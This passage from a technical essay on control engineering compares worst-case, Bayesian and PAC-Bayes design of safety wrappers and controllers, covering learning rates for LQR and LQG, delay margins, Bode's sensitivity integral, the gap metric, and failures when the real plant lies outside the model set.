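Frauenknecht and colleagues then let a learning algorithm explore three simulated machines, the most complex of which was a drone with 12 state variables. They left out the linearisation errors and the feedback that keeps the plant near its planned path, and applied the entry condition only to the planned path, not to the region around it. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantee. UPSi caused substantially fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter that did not restrict plans to well-modelled regions, and the learned controllers performed about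 as well as those trained without a filter. UPSi still takes too long to find a plan, which the researchers list among its main limitations, and they have not yet tested it on hardware.

### The value of a test

The engineer can also use a posterior to calculate the value of collecting more data. Suppose a crash has a loss of L = 100 in the running example. With the prior alone, the best trigger height is 0.81 m, and its expected loss, including the remaining risk, is 0.89. If the engineer first ran the four tests from the section on building the model, the standard deviation of d would fall from 0.8 to 0.42, and the best trigger height would depend on the readings.

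Averaging over all the readings the prior allows gives an expected cost of 0.61. The four tests therefore reduce the expected cost by 0.27, as much as lowering the trigger by 27 cm would at no added risk. The first test alone reduces it by 0.14, and the other three together by about 0.13. If running each test adds 0.1 to the expected cost, the engineer should run the first but not the other three as a batch.

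An engineer using a worst-case criterion cannot make this calculation. Before the tests, the engineer knows only that |d| ≤ 2 and has to assume the worst possible readings, which leave d = 2 in the set and the trigger at 0.67 m. The tests therefore have no value under this criterion. The engineer can still run them and shrink the set afterwards, but needs some other reason to run them.

A Bayesian wrapper can be less conservative after it receives the readings. With the average reading of 1 m/s² from the earlier example, the posterior mean of d is 0.72, which is worse than the prior mean of 0. The best trigger height still falls from 0.81 m to 0.71 m, because the engineer no longer has to allow for the largest disturbances. Similarly, Wabersich and Zeilinger updated their pendulum model after each attempt, and their filter intervened less often as the model improved.

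However, the theorem covers one posterior at a time, and each update uses a new one. If each of eight versions of the model is reliable with probability 99%, the union bound guarantees only a 92% probability that all eight are reliable.

The same reasoning can apply while the machine is running. A controller can choose some commands partly to gain information about the plant, which control engineers call dual control. Calculating the best commands exactly requires considering every possible future measurement, which is feasible only for very small problems.

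### PAC-Bayes bounds

Everything so far in this section depends on the prior. PAC-Bayes methods provide a bound on average cost that holds even if the prior is poor. Their prior is a distribution over controllers, not plants, and the engineer must choose it before seeing the data. The methods then shift probability towards controllers that did well on the data and draw one at random from the resulting distribution.

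Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, apply this to a plant with known dynamics and an unknown noise distribution. The data are S recorded noise sequences. If P is the prior, Q the posterior and C the largest possible cost of a run, then with probability at least 1 − δ the drawn controller θ satisfies

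$$\text{true cost} \le \text{cost on the data} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8S},$$

where λ is a positive number that the engineer fixes in advance. The true cost is the average over new noise from the same source. A bad prior makes the bound looser but not false.

Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues find Q by multiplying the prior by e^{−λ × cost on the data}, which minimises the average of the bound. With their recommended λ, the last two terms add up to 0.32 C for 8 sequences and 0.04 C for 512, at δ = 0.2. Bayes' rule would be useless for finding Q because the noise doesn't depend on which controller is in use. The recorded sequences are therefore equally probable under every controller, and the posterior would equal the prior.

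*A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to unknown plants, such as machines from one production line whose parameters differ. It bounds the average quadratic cost over the production line, the noise and the random choice of controller. The cost is not capped, but its average is finite because each run has a fixed length and the plant's coefficients have known limits.

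The guaranteed bound can be very loose, because it adds the effect of feedback to the plant's own growth even when the feedback counteracts that growth. Suppose the deviation grows by a factor of up to 1.2 per step and feedback subtracts 0.7 from that factor. The true factor is at most 0.5, but the formula uses 1.9, and for a run of 10 steps one of its terms contains 1.9²⁰, or about 376,000. Luo and colleagues replace this term with an estimate from the data when they train the controller. For plants with several state variables, the printed formula also uses the largest entry of a matrix as a limit on how much the matrix can amplify a signal, but a matrix can amplify a signal by more than that.

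Both bounds concern average cost, so neither limits the probability that a particular machine will cross a safety limit. An engineer could include violations in the cost, but the bound would still apply to the average over runs or machines.

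## What each design costs when the true system is inside the model set

Both guarantees require the real plant to be among those the engineer modelled. When it is, the engineer can compare designs by how much performance they lose relative to knowing the plant exactly, and by how much data they need before they work at all. Control theorists have studied both questions most fully for LQR with unknown matrices A and B, because they can analyse every method on that problem. Their results apply only in part to wrappers, which intervene occasionally, because the controllers they studied drive the plant at every step.

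In the usual set-up, the engineer runs N separate experiments with random commands, estimates A and B by least squares, and designs a fixed gain. The excess cost is the long-run average cost of that gain on the true plant minus the cost of the LQR gain for the true A and B.

### A plant with one unknown number

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an ordinary estimation error leaves the plant unstable. The plant is x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t with a = 1.05, and the engineer knows everything except a. Effort has a weight of 1,000 and deviation a weight of 1, so the best controller does little more than stabilise the plant. Its gain is 0.106, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.05 − 0.106 = 0.944.

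If the estimate of a is 1.01, certainty equivalence gives a gain of 0.042. The true plant's deviation then grows by a factor of 1.008 at each step, without limit. The same happens with any estimate that is more than about 0.034 too low.

Suppose the engineer also knows that the estimate is wrong by at most 0.09, so a lies between 0.92 and 1.10. The table compares four designs for three possible true values of a. Regret is a gain's excess cost on a particular plant.

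| What the design minimises | Gain | Excess cost if a = 1.01 | Excess cost if a = 1.05 | Excess cost if a = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for the estimate, 1.01 | 0.042 | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| Average cost over the range | 0.128 | 78% | 3% | 46% |
| Worst-case regret over the range | 0.1385 | 91% | 6% | 24% |
| Worst-case cost over the range | 0.195 | 165% | 29% | 0% |

Since instability has infinite cost, the three designs that use the range stabilise every plant in it. This protection adds a lot to the cost if the estimate was right all along. Minimising the worst-case cost amounts to designing for a = 1.10, the most unstable plant in the range, so a milder plant receives far more command than it needs.

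Guaranteeing stability alone requires much less precise knowledge of a. Fujinami and colleagues point out that the LQR gain for a = 1.8, which is 1.24, stabilises every plant with a between 0.3 and 1.8. An engineer who knows a only to within 0.75 can therefore choose this gain, but its cost on the true plant is about 14 times the optimum.

### How fast the excess cost shrinks

Sarah Dean and colleagues bounded the excess cost of robust control, the usual name for worst-case design in this literature. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) explains the method, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cost. This bound is the cost on the estimated plant multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ limits how much a signal can grow in one pass around the loop through the controller and the model error. By the small-gain theorem,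 a controller with γ below 1 stabilises every plant within the error bounds.

If the errors in A and B are each at most ε, and ε is small enough, the excess cost is at most

$$10\,(1+\|K_\star\|)\,\Psi_\star\,J_\star\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

Here K⋆ and J⋆ are the optimal gain and its cost, and Ψ⋆ is the H-infinity norm of the optimal loop from noise to state. Least-squares errors shrink like 1/√N, so this bound does too. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many experiments.

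Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that certainty equivalence does better once the errors are small. Its excess cost is proportional to ε², and therefore to 1/N. The cost curve is flat at the optimal gain, so a small error in the gain has a second-order effect. In the one-variable plant, an estimate that is 0.01 too low raises the cost by 3.9%, one that is 0.005 too low raises it by 0.8%, and one that is 0.0025 too low raises it by 0.2%. However, the theorem requires a much smaller ε than Dean's bound does.

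Using an improved analysis, Fujinami and colleagues proved that a form of robust control, which accounts for uncertainty, learns at a rate of 1/N, as does the method that ignores uncertainty. The method that ignores uncertainty had seemed to learn faster because the earlier comparison was between upper bounds, which can be loose.

Dean and colleagues also tried a second procedure, which uses the error bounds only to guarantee stability. It performed better than their first one when the errors were small. Mania and colleagues explain that when errors are small, the stability constraint no longer restricts the choice of gain, so the procedure gives the certainty-equivalent controller. An engineer can therefore have protection while data are scarce without a permanent loss of performance.

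### The term that remains when N is large

With all three methods at 1/N, the comparison depends on what multiplies it. For large N, the best excess cost that any method can achieve is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H\cdot FI^{-1}\big).$$

The matrix H measures how quickly the cost rises when the engineer designs for slightly wrong coefficients. FI, the Fisher information, measures how much one experiment reveals about the coefficients, and its inverse divided by N is approximately the covariance of the estimation error. The trace, tr, sums sensitivity times error variance over the unknown coefficients. A coefficient that the experiments barely determine adds little to the expected cost if the best gain hardly depends on it.

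In the one-variable example, H is about 63,000. If a single experiment determines a with a standard deviation of 0.1, FI is 100. The excess cost of certainty equivalence after N experiments is about H/(2N · FI), or 314/N. The optimal cost is 112, so the excess falls to 1% of it after 280 experiments.

For robust control, Fujinami and colleagues obtain a larger term, d‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N, where d is the number of unknown coefficients. The norm measures the harm from the most harmful direction of error, and multiplying by d treats all d directions as equally harmful. The two terms are the same if that is true. A plant with three state variables and three commands has 18 unknown coefficients, so robust control's term is about 18 times larger when one direction accounts for nearly all the harm.

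Expected-performance design reaches the smaller term, up to a constant factor. Roboticists call this design domain randomisation when they train a controller on many simulated plants with randomly varied parameters. The bound includes a penalty for the spread of the distribution, so minimising the bound alone would mean using no spread, which is certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues instead recommend a uniform distribution over the confidence ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's width shrinks like 1/√N, so the penalty shrinks like 1/N and does not change the rate. With a fixed distribution, such as one an engineer chose from manufacturers' tolerances, the penalty would not disappear as N grew.

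The finding that robust control is less efficient is less well supported. Its larger term is an upper bound, and Fujinami and colleagues only conjecture that it is tight. The robust design they analyse is also unusual, because it minimises worst-case regret instead of worst-case cost. They chose this criterion to simplify the analysis.

There is reason to doubt the conjecture for that criterion. When the ellipsoid is small, the regret of a gain on a plant is nearly proportional to the squared distance between that gain and the best gain for the plant. The best gains for all the plants in the ellipsoid are spread nearly symmetrically around the certainty-equivalent gain, so that gain nearly minimises the largest distance to any of them. With enough data, minimising worst-case regret should therefore give almost the same gain as certainty equivalence, and the same leading term.

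Minimising worst-case cost doesn't have this symmetry. Cost usually rises steadily from one side of the ellipsoid to the other, so the controller is designed for a plant near the high-cost edge, such as a = 1.10 in the table. That edge is about 1/√N from the centre, so the excess cost is of order 1/N with a larger constant. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for ordinary worst-case design than for the version in the theorem.

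### Before there is enough data

All these rates apply only after the burn-in time, the amount of data below which the theory gives no meaningful bound. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) that results for finite data usually contain constants much larger than the true ones. These results are better for showing what makes a plant hard to learn than for predicting how many experiments are needed to learn it.

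In the bounds of Fujinami and colleagues, the number of experiments sufficient for certainty equivalence grows with the tenth power of the size of the Riccati solution P. In the one-variable example, P is 112, and its tenth power is about 3 × 10²⁰. For robust control, the corresponding quantity is the larger of P⁴, about 1.6 × 10⁸, and 1/r², where r is the radius of a region around the true plant. For any set of plausible plants in that region, the LQR gain for one of them stabilises all the others. A general theorem guarantees only r = 2 × 10⁻¹³, but r = 0.75 works here, given the range from 0.3 to 1.8. This reduces 1/r² from more than 10²⁵ to less than 2.

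Robust control can work with a coarse estimate because its criterion is infinite for any gain that does not stabilise every plant in the confidence set. If the set contains the true plant, and some gain stabilises the whole set, the design must stabilise the true plant. Certainty equivalence has no such safeguard, so it works only when the estimate is close enough.

Matni and colleagues compared the two methods in 100 simulated trials on the three-variable plant from Umenberger and Schön's benchmark, again with six-step experiments. Even after 100 experiments, certainty equivalence left the plant unstable in about 10% of trials. Dean's robust method abruptly began stabilising the plant in every trial after a small number of experiments. In the trials where certainty equivalence stabilised the plant, it had the lower cost.

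Fujinami and colleagues added averaging to the comparison, using the same plant and 500 random seeds. Averaging and robust control both stabilised the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Averaging then converged faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. They also compared averaging with certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum, using controllers that planned ahead and replanned at each step. Over 100 random seeds, averaging again did better with little data and equally well with more.

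Theory does not yet explain why averaging works so well with little data. Its proven burn-in time is longer than that of certainty equivalence, the opposite of what the simulations show. The obstacle in the proof is that, when the distribution is wide, Fujinami and colleagues cannot rule out a gain with very high costs near the true plant, because low costs elsewhere can keep its average low. A worst-case criterion rules out such a gain directly.

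The averaging algorithm starts from the certainty-equivalent gain and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the total cost over a sample of plants. Each adjustment leaves out any plant that the current gain does not stabilise, so nothing in the adjustment pushes the gain towards stabilising those plants.

Later work has supplied some of the missing guarantees. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that this kind of search finds the best gain if the sampled plants are similar enough. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) preserves stability and lowers the average cost at every step. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, recommend drawing new plants at each step, which gave better and less variable controllers than reusing one sample.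 *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) extends the search to controllers that also use past data and so, unlike a single fixed gain, could respond differently to different plants.

### Noisy and partial measurements

The results so far assume that the controller measures the whole state exactly. With noisy measurements of only part of the state, the problem becomes LQG with an unknown model. Mania and colleagues proved that the bound on certainty equivalence's excess cost is still proportional to the square of the model error. For robust control, Zheng, Furieri and colleagues proved a bound proportional to the model error itself, which again shrinks more slowly as the error falls (*Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, 2020). Their method covers only plants that are stable without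 feedback, but it guarantees stability for every model error up to the stated size.

A bound on one method leaves open whether a better method exists. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, settle this for large N with a lower bound on the excess cost. For every algorithm that turns the data into a fixed, stabilising linear controller,

$$\text{worst expected excess cost near the true plant} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4N}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H\cdot FI^{-1}\big).$$

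Lee and colleagues take the worst case over a small neighbourhood of the true plant to exclude a trivial exception. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same controller has no excess cost on the plant for which that controller is optimal, but it fails on most plants in the neighbourhood. The excess cost of certainty equivalence approaches ½ tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N, so for large N no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor of two by this measure. Giving the controller a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not avoid the bound.

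The bound applies only after its own burn-in time. With less data, a fixed robust controller that ignores the measurements can do better than one based on them. The result also doesn't cover controllers that keep learning during operation.

Lee and colleagues then computed H and FI for plants that control engineers have long considered fragile, meaning that a small model error can badly degrade control. This is close to saying that H is large. One of their examples follows Doyle's proof that LQG controllers can have an arbitrarily small tolerance for model error. In this example, a parameter σ sets both the sensor noise and the weight on control effort. As σ shrinks, H grows like 2,048/σ^{3/2}, while the information per experiment approaches a constant. Reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore requires about a thousand times as much data for the same excess cost, although the optimal cost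 hardly changes.

A better sensor can make learning harder. When sensor noise is low and control effort is only lightly penalized, the optimal controller is very aggressive and leaves the loop close to instability, where small errors in the model have large effects. An engineer can reduce this sensitivity by designing as if the sensor were noisier than it is, but this makes performance permanently worse.

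The second example is a non-minimum-phase plant, which first moves the wrong way after a command. A parameter ξ describes how close part of the plant's state is to being invisible to the sensor. Halving ξ multiplies the excess cost by about 16 and doubles the ratio of excess cost to optimal cost. Experiments on this plant become more informative as ξ shrinks, but the sensitivity grows faster.

In the third example, increasing a sensor setting s raises the sensitivity in proportion to s and lowers the information in proportion to 1/s², so doubling s requires eight times as much data. Adding strong random commands during the experiments raised the information nearly 1,000-fold, but each doubling of s still multiplied the data requirement by eight.

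Random commands can be needed to identify the system even when the controller measures the whole state. If an experiment always uses the same feedback u = −kx, its data determine only the combination a − bk, not a and b separately. Lee and colleagues show that data collected under a nearly optimal controller can fail to identify the coefficients an engineer needs to improve it.

### From controllers to wrappers

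These results apply to the backup's running cost when a wrapper uses LQR as its backup. The backup runs only occasionally, so this cost is a small part of the wrapper's performance, and where the wrapper intervenes usually matters more. The argument for the 1/N rate does not extend to that choice. It relies on LQR's cost curve being flat at the optimum, so that small errors in either direction do little harm. A wrapper that intervenes slightly too late breaks a limit, which is much worse than the nuisance of intervening slightly too early.

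Certainty equivalence is nearly optimal for LQR but a poor way to set a trigger height, as the descending vehicle shows. Suppose the vehicle's true disturbance is d = 1 m/s², for which it needs 0.50 m to stop, and each test measures d with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², as before. A certainty-equivalent wrapper triggers at the stopping distance for the estimated d. The estimate is too low half the time, so half of the wrappers designed this way trigger too late. More tests reduce the impact speed but not the probability of impact.

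A wrapper that covers d up to the top of the 95% confidence interval avoids most of these crashes. If the readings average 1 m/s², its trigger height falls from 0.66 m after 4 tests to 0.526 m after 100 and 0.502 m after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 tests, the unnecessary height falls from 2.6 cm to about 0.25 cm, at the slower 1/√N rate. The margin cannot shrink faster than the estimation error it has to cover.

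Minimising expected cost is no quicker. With a crash loss of L = 100 and a prior that adds almost no information, the best margin is about 4.0 standard deviations after 100 tests and 4.5 after 10,000. The number of standard deviations grows because the margin takes up less height as tests accumulate, while the loss from a crash stays the same.

The small-sample results apply better to wrappers. Robust control works even with a coarse estimate because it excludes any gain that fails for some model in the set, and a wrapper's safety proof has the same form. A backup whose control cost is 14 times the optimum may be acceptable if it runs for only a few seconds a year.

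But the high gain of such a backup can shrink the region it certifies, as it did for the H-infinity backup. When commands are limited to between −1 and 1, a backup with a gain of 0.106 reaches the limit at a deviation of 9.4, while one with a gain of 1.24 reaches it at 0.8. The wrapper may therefore have to intervene much earlier with the higher gain.

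## How the worst-case guarantee fails outside the model set

A worst-case theorem has the form "if the plant is in the model set, the loss is at most the bound". If the plant is outside the set, the loss may be higher or lower than the bound, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Both outcomes are possible for the one-variable plant from the H-infinity design, dx/dt = x + u + w.

### A faster plant and a delayed one

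The controller is u = −kx, where k is 2.41 for LQR and 3.10 for the H-infinity design. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability for model errors of size up to 0.54 with the LQR gain and 0.64 with the H-infinity gain.

Suppose the engineer's model is wrong only about the plant's growth rate, which is a instead of 1. Under feedback the deviation follows dx/dt = −(k − a)x + w, which is stable as long as a is less than k. The LQR loop stays stable up to a growth rate of 2.41 and the H-infinity loop up to 3.10, although the theorem covers them only up to 1.54 and 1.64. Some errors even improve performance. If a = −1, so that the plant returns to its set point on its own, the error has size 2, about three times the guaranteed limit for the H-infinity loop, but that loop's norm falls from 1.55 to 0.79.

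Now suppose that the growth rate is right but each command reaches the plant τ seconds late:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau) + w(t).$$

Stability ends at the delay for which the loop can sustain an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting x = e^{jωt} and setting w to zero gives two conditions, k cos ωτ = 1 and k sin ωτ = ω. Squaring and adding them gives ω = √(k² − 1), so the longest tolerable delay is

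$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\arccos(1/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-1}}.$$

The delay margin is 0.52 seconds for the LQR gain and 0.42 seconds for the H-infinity gain. With a delay of 0.47 seconds, the LQR loop still settles, and its oscillation shrinks by about 39% per cycle. The H-infinity controller has the larger guaranteed set, but its loop is unstable at this delay, and the oscillation grows by about 53% per cycle.

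The guarantee is still true, because it covers only models in the set, and the delay was never in the set. Every delay, however short, has size 2, because its relative error reaches 200% at some frequency, as with the late engine in the section on model sets. A delay of a hundredth of a second is harmless in both loops, but the theorem doesn't cover it either.

### Putting the delay in the set

A worst-case designer can reply that the engineer chose the wrong set. If commands may arrive up to 0.47 seconds late, the set should include those delays. With those delays included, the only constant gains that stabilise every plant in the set are those between 1 and about 2.73, and of these, a gain of about 1.57 gives the smallest worst-case norm.

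When the delay doesn't occur, this protection raises the average cost by 20% compared with the gain of 3.10. It also roughly halves the size of other model errors that the small-gain theorem allows, from 0.64 to 0.31.

A controller that remembers the commands still on their way to the plant could do better than a constant gain, but only up to a limit. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that if a plant's deviations grow at rate p and the loop has a delay τ, the loop must amplify some measurement noise by a factor of at least e^{pτ} under any linear controller. A deviation grows by the same factor, e^{pτ}, before the first correction arrives. For the one-variable plant and a delay of 0.47 seconds, this factor is 1.6.

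One example is a person balancing a stick on one hand, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds between seeing and moving. The calculated minimum amplification is 2.6 for a stick 1.5 m long and 6.7 for one a quarter as long, which is why short sticks are harder to balance. Looking at the middle of the longer stick instead of its top raises its minimum to about 8, because some movements of the stick barely show at that point. A better control rule cannot lower these minimums, so an engineer has to shorten the delay, move the sensor or change the machine.

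Enlarging the model set can leave no states that can be certified as safe. Wang, Borquez and Bansal found this with a simulated pendulum and a model trained on 300 samples. They took error bounds from 5,000 further samples at 95% coverage and applied the same bounds at every state. The largest errors therefore set the bounds even where the model was more accurate, and the resulting safe set was empty.

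### Bode's sensitivity integral

The trade-off between growth rate and delay is an instance of a general law of feedback. Let L be the combined response of controller and plant, which is k/(s − 1) in the example. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance added to the plant's output. Feedback reduces the disturbance at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1.

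Hendrik Bode showed that these effects are linked across frequencies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the version for plants that may be unstable. If L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i),$$

where the pᵢ are the unstable growth rates of L. For a stable plant and controller the integral is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. An unstable plant is worse off because the amplification must exceed the reduction.

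This law does not apply to the idealised one-variable loop, because its L falls only as fast as 1/ω. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a correction for such loops. With it, the integral here is π(1 − k/2), which is −0.65 for the LQR gain and −1.72 for the H-infinity gain. In this idealised loop, a higher gain therefore lowers the sensitivity at every frequency and amplifies nothing.

Real sensors and actuators always add some lag. With any extra lag or delay, the integral becomes π at every gain, so raising the gain no longer reduces it. The table shows the effect of a 0.3-second delay, under which both loops remain stable.

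| | LQR, k = 2.41 | H-infinity, k = 3.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a steady disturbance | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Largest sensitivity, 0.3 s delay | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Longest delay tolerated | 0.52 s | 0.42 s |
| Largest growth rate tolerated | 2.41 | 3.10 |

The H-infinity gain suppresses slow disturbances better but amplifies those near 4 radians per second more. A high sensitivity peak is also a warning about stability, because 1/|S| measures how close the loop comes to instability at each frequency.

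In principle, an engineer could make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over high frequencies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover point out that this needs excessive bandwidth and is rarely practical. Suppose that feedback on the one-variable plant has no effect above 10 radians per second and the engineer wants to halve all disturbances below 2 radians per second. The sensitivity between those two frequencies must then average at least 1.76.

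The law applies to every linear controller, including LQR. It affects worst-case design at frequencies where the set contains little model error, because the optimisation does little to limit sensitivity there. If the real error is at those frequencies, a controller tuned closely to the set can perform worse than one not tuned to it.

### When a small excursion does little harm

An engineer who suspects that the plant is slightly outside the model set needs a measure of distance from the set that reflects what happens under feedback. The gap metric is better for this than the error size used in the small-gain theorem, which is the same for every delay. Georgiou and Smith (2008), in *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time*, describe how Zames and El-Sakkary introduced the gap metric to control theory.

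To define it, collect all the pairs of finite-energy command and response that each plant allows. Take a pair of size 1 from one plant and find the nearest pair from the other. The gap is the largest distance this can produce, starting from either plant. It is 0 for identical plants and never more than 1. Glenn Vinnicombe's variant, the ν-gap, is never larger and is easier to compute. For plants with one command and one measurement it is

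$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2) = \max_\omega \frac{|P_1(j\omega)-P_2(j\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1(j\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2(j\omega)|^2}},$$

provided that the two plants also meet a condition on how their combined frequency response winds around the origin. Otherwise it is 1.

The matching stability margin, b, is the reciprocal of an H-infinity norm that measures how much the loop amplifies disturbances at the plant's input and output. A controller with margin b for the model stabilises every plant whose gap from the model is less than b.

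In the example, the margin b is 0.383 for the LQR gain and 0.307 for the H-infinity gain, which reverses the ranking from the small-gain theorem. By Georgiou and Smith's formula, 0.383 is the largest margin any linear controller can achieve for this plant, so the LQR gain happens to be the best worst-case design when the engineer measures model error by the gap. A delay of 0.47 seconds amounts to a ν-gap of 0.375, which is inside the LQR loop's margin but outside the H-infinity loop's.

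The gap also limits the damage from an excursion, which does little harm if it is small in the gap metric and leaves most of the margin intact. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025) restates Vinnicombe's result that moving to a plant at distance δ lowers the margin by at most δ. The loop's response changes by at most δ divided by the product of the old and new margins. A delay of 0.1 seconds has a ν-gap of about 0.095, so the LQR loop keeps a margin of at least 0.29 and its response changes by at most 0.87, compared with an original norm of 2.6.

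Some plants have almost no margin under any controller. Georgiou and Smith give the example of a bicycle steered by its rear wheel. In their model, no controller can stabilise it at 1.5 m/s, and at speeds close to that, the best possible margin is close to zero. The bicycle could therefore fall over because of a gap between the model and the real bicycle that would be harmless for most machines.

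The gap can also be too pessimistic. For the gain of 3.10, it guarantees stability only up to a growth rate of about 1.95, although the loop is stable up to 3.10. Like the H-infinity norm, the gap doesn't account for limits on the state and the command, so a small gap doesn't ensure that a wrapper keeps the plant inside its safe set.

The engineer also cannot compute the gap to a plant whose true dynamics are unknown. Renganathan instead treats the plant's parameters as random and bounds the probability that the gap exceeds a threshold. This bound indicates how likely a harmful excursion is, but it requires a distribution over plants, which worst-case design was supposed to avoid.

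### The descending vehicle beyond its bound

For the descending vehicle, a small excursion has an effect that is easy to calculate. The worst-case wrapper assumes that the downward disturbance d is at most 2 m/s² and triggers at 0.67 m. If d is larger, the vehicle reaches the ground with speed

$$v = \sqrt{4 - 2(5-d)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{3}(d-2)}\ \text{m/s}.$$

With d = 2.5, the impact speed is 0.82 m/s, or 41% of the original 2 m/s. The speed rises steeply just outside the set, reaching 0.12 m/s when d exceeds the bound by only 0.01. The impact energy, however, rises in proportion to the excess, and at d = 2.5 it is a sixth of what it would be without braking. Whether a small excursion is a disaster therefore depends on how hard an impact the vehicle's legs can withstand.

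The worst-case trigger can still help outside its model set. A wrapper designed for d = 0 triggers at 0.40 m, and with d = 2.5 its vehicle would land at 1.41 m/s. The benefit shrinks as d grows and disappears at d = 5, where full thrust only cancels the disturbance and the vehicle hits the ground at 2 m/s from any trigger height. Changing the wrapper cannot fix this, because the vehicle needs a stronger engine.

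### How plants leave the set in practice

When a model omits delays, flexible parts or slow actuators, the real plant often oscillates in ways the model doesn't predict. The plant can also leave its safe set even though the wrapper intervened as designed. Wang, Borquez and Bansal produced this failure with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, carrying a payload at constant speed. They built one filter on a standard model with three state variables, in which the robot's turning rate responds to commands instantly. The filter let the robot drive straight to the edge of the supposed safe set and then commanded the sharpest possible turn, but the robot still left the test area. A second filter used a learned model that included the turning rate as a state and allowed for model error. It intervened earlier and kept the robot inside. They show only one run with each filter, so the test doesn't establish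 how common the failure is.

**Saturation.** As the one-variable plant showed earlier, feedback cannot bring an unstable plant back once the deviation is too large for the actuator. If the controller adds up past errors, the sum also keeps growing while the actuator is at its limit, so the plant overshoots when it returns. Saturation is the easiest departure to detect, because the wrapper can compare the command it sent with what the actuator delivered.

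**Changed surroundings.** A steady wind, a heavier load or a fan switched on beside a drone typically causes prediction errors that keep the same sign. The wrapper may detect these errors too late to correct for them. With d = 2.5, full thrust slows the descending vehicle at 2.5 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² or more that the model set implies. If the wrapper measures this only after applying full thrust, the vehicle is already below 0.67 m and no stronger command is available.

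Designers of legged robots often represent disturbances from the surroundings as pushes up to a maximum force. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap and stay upright. In simulated tests, a trained adversary pushes its torso with up to 30 N in any direction. The researchers also intend these pushes to help cover differences between the simulator and the real robot. But a fixed force limit is an imperfect way to account for other model errors. The error from a delay, for example, grows with the size of the robot's movements, so the limit covers it only while the movements are small.

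*MAGICS* (2024) compares two controllers that learned to drive a simulated running robot, Half Cheetah, while an adversary applied extra torques to its paws. When an excessively large torque overturned the robot, one controller flipped it upright and returned to its normal gait. Under the other, the robot moved awkwardly on its face and back. Over five training runs, the first controller's method also reached about 2.7 times the cumulative reward of the second's. Neither result proves a bound on the torque the robot can withstand, because the theory for the *MAGICS* method shows only that training converges when it starts close enough to a solution.

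A broken part usually causes a sudden jump in the prediction error. In the one-variable plant, the LQR loop stays stable if the actuator loses up to 59% of its strength, and the H-infinity loop if it loses up to 68%. The theorem guarantees stability up to 54% and 64%, so it is only slightly conservative for this fault. A frozen sensor looks different, because the measured state stops responding to commands while the real state continues to change.

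When a learned controller enters unfamiliar states, the model's prediction errors are large in some regions and small in others, and a learned model's error bars may stay narrow even where the errors are large. Wang, Borquez and Bansal trained their TurtleBot model on 120 runs of about five seconds, with a new random command at every time step. Random left and right turns mostly cancel, so the data probably contain few long turns at full rate. But the safety controller uses such turns, and a learned controller could also hold a turn for much longer than the random commands did.

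Engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof because the proof holds for any controller, but only if the model set is correct at every state the plant can reach under the wrapper. In practice, they check the set mostly at states that earlier controllers visited. A retrained controller can take the plant to other states, where an existing error in the model matters for the first time.

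## How the expected-performance guarantee fails when the prior excludes the true system

Expected-performance design minimises an average weighted by the posterior. A plant with zero posterior weight doesn't affect that average, so the design can perform arbitrarily badly on it. This can be harder to notice than a failure of worst-case design, because the posterior's error bars can be very narrow around a wrong answer.

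In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model misspecified if no value of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data. More data gradually removes the influence of a poor prior over the right family of models, but generally doesn't help if the family is wrong.

### Doyle's counterexample

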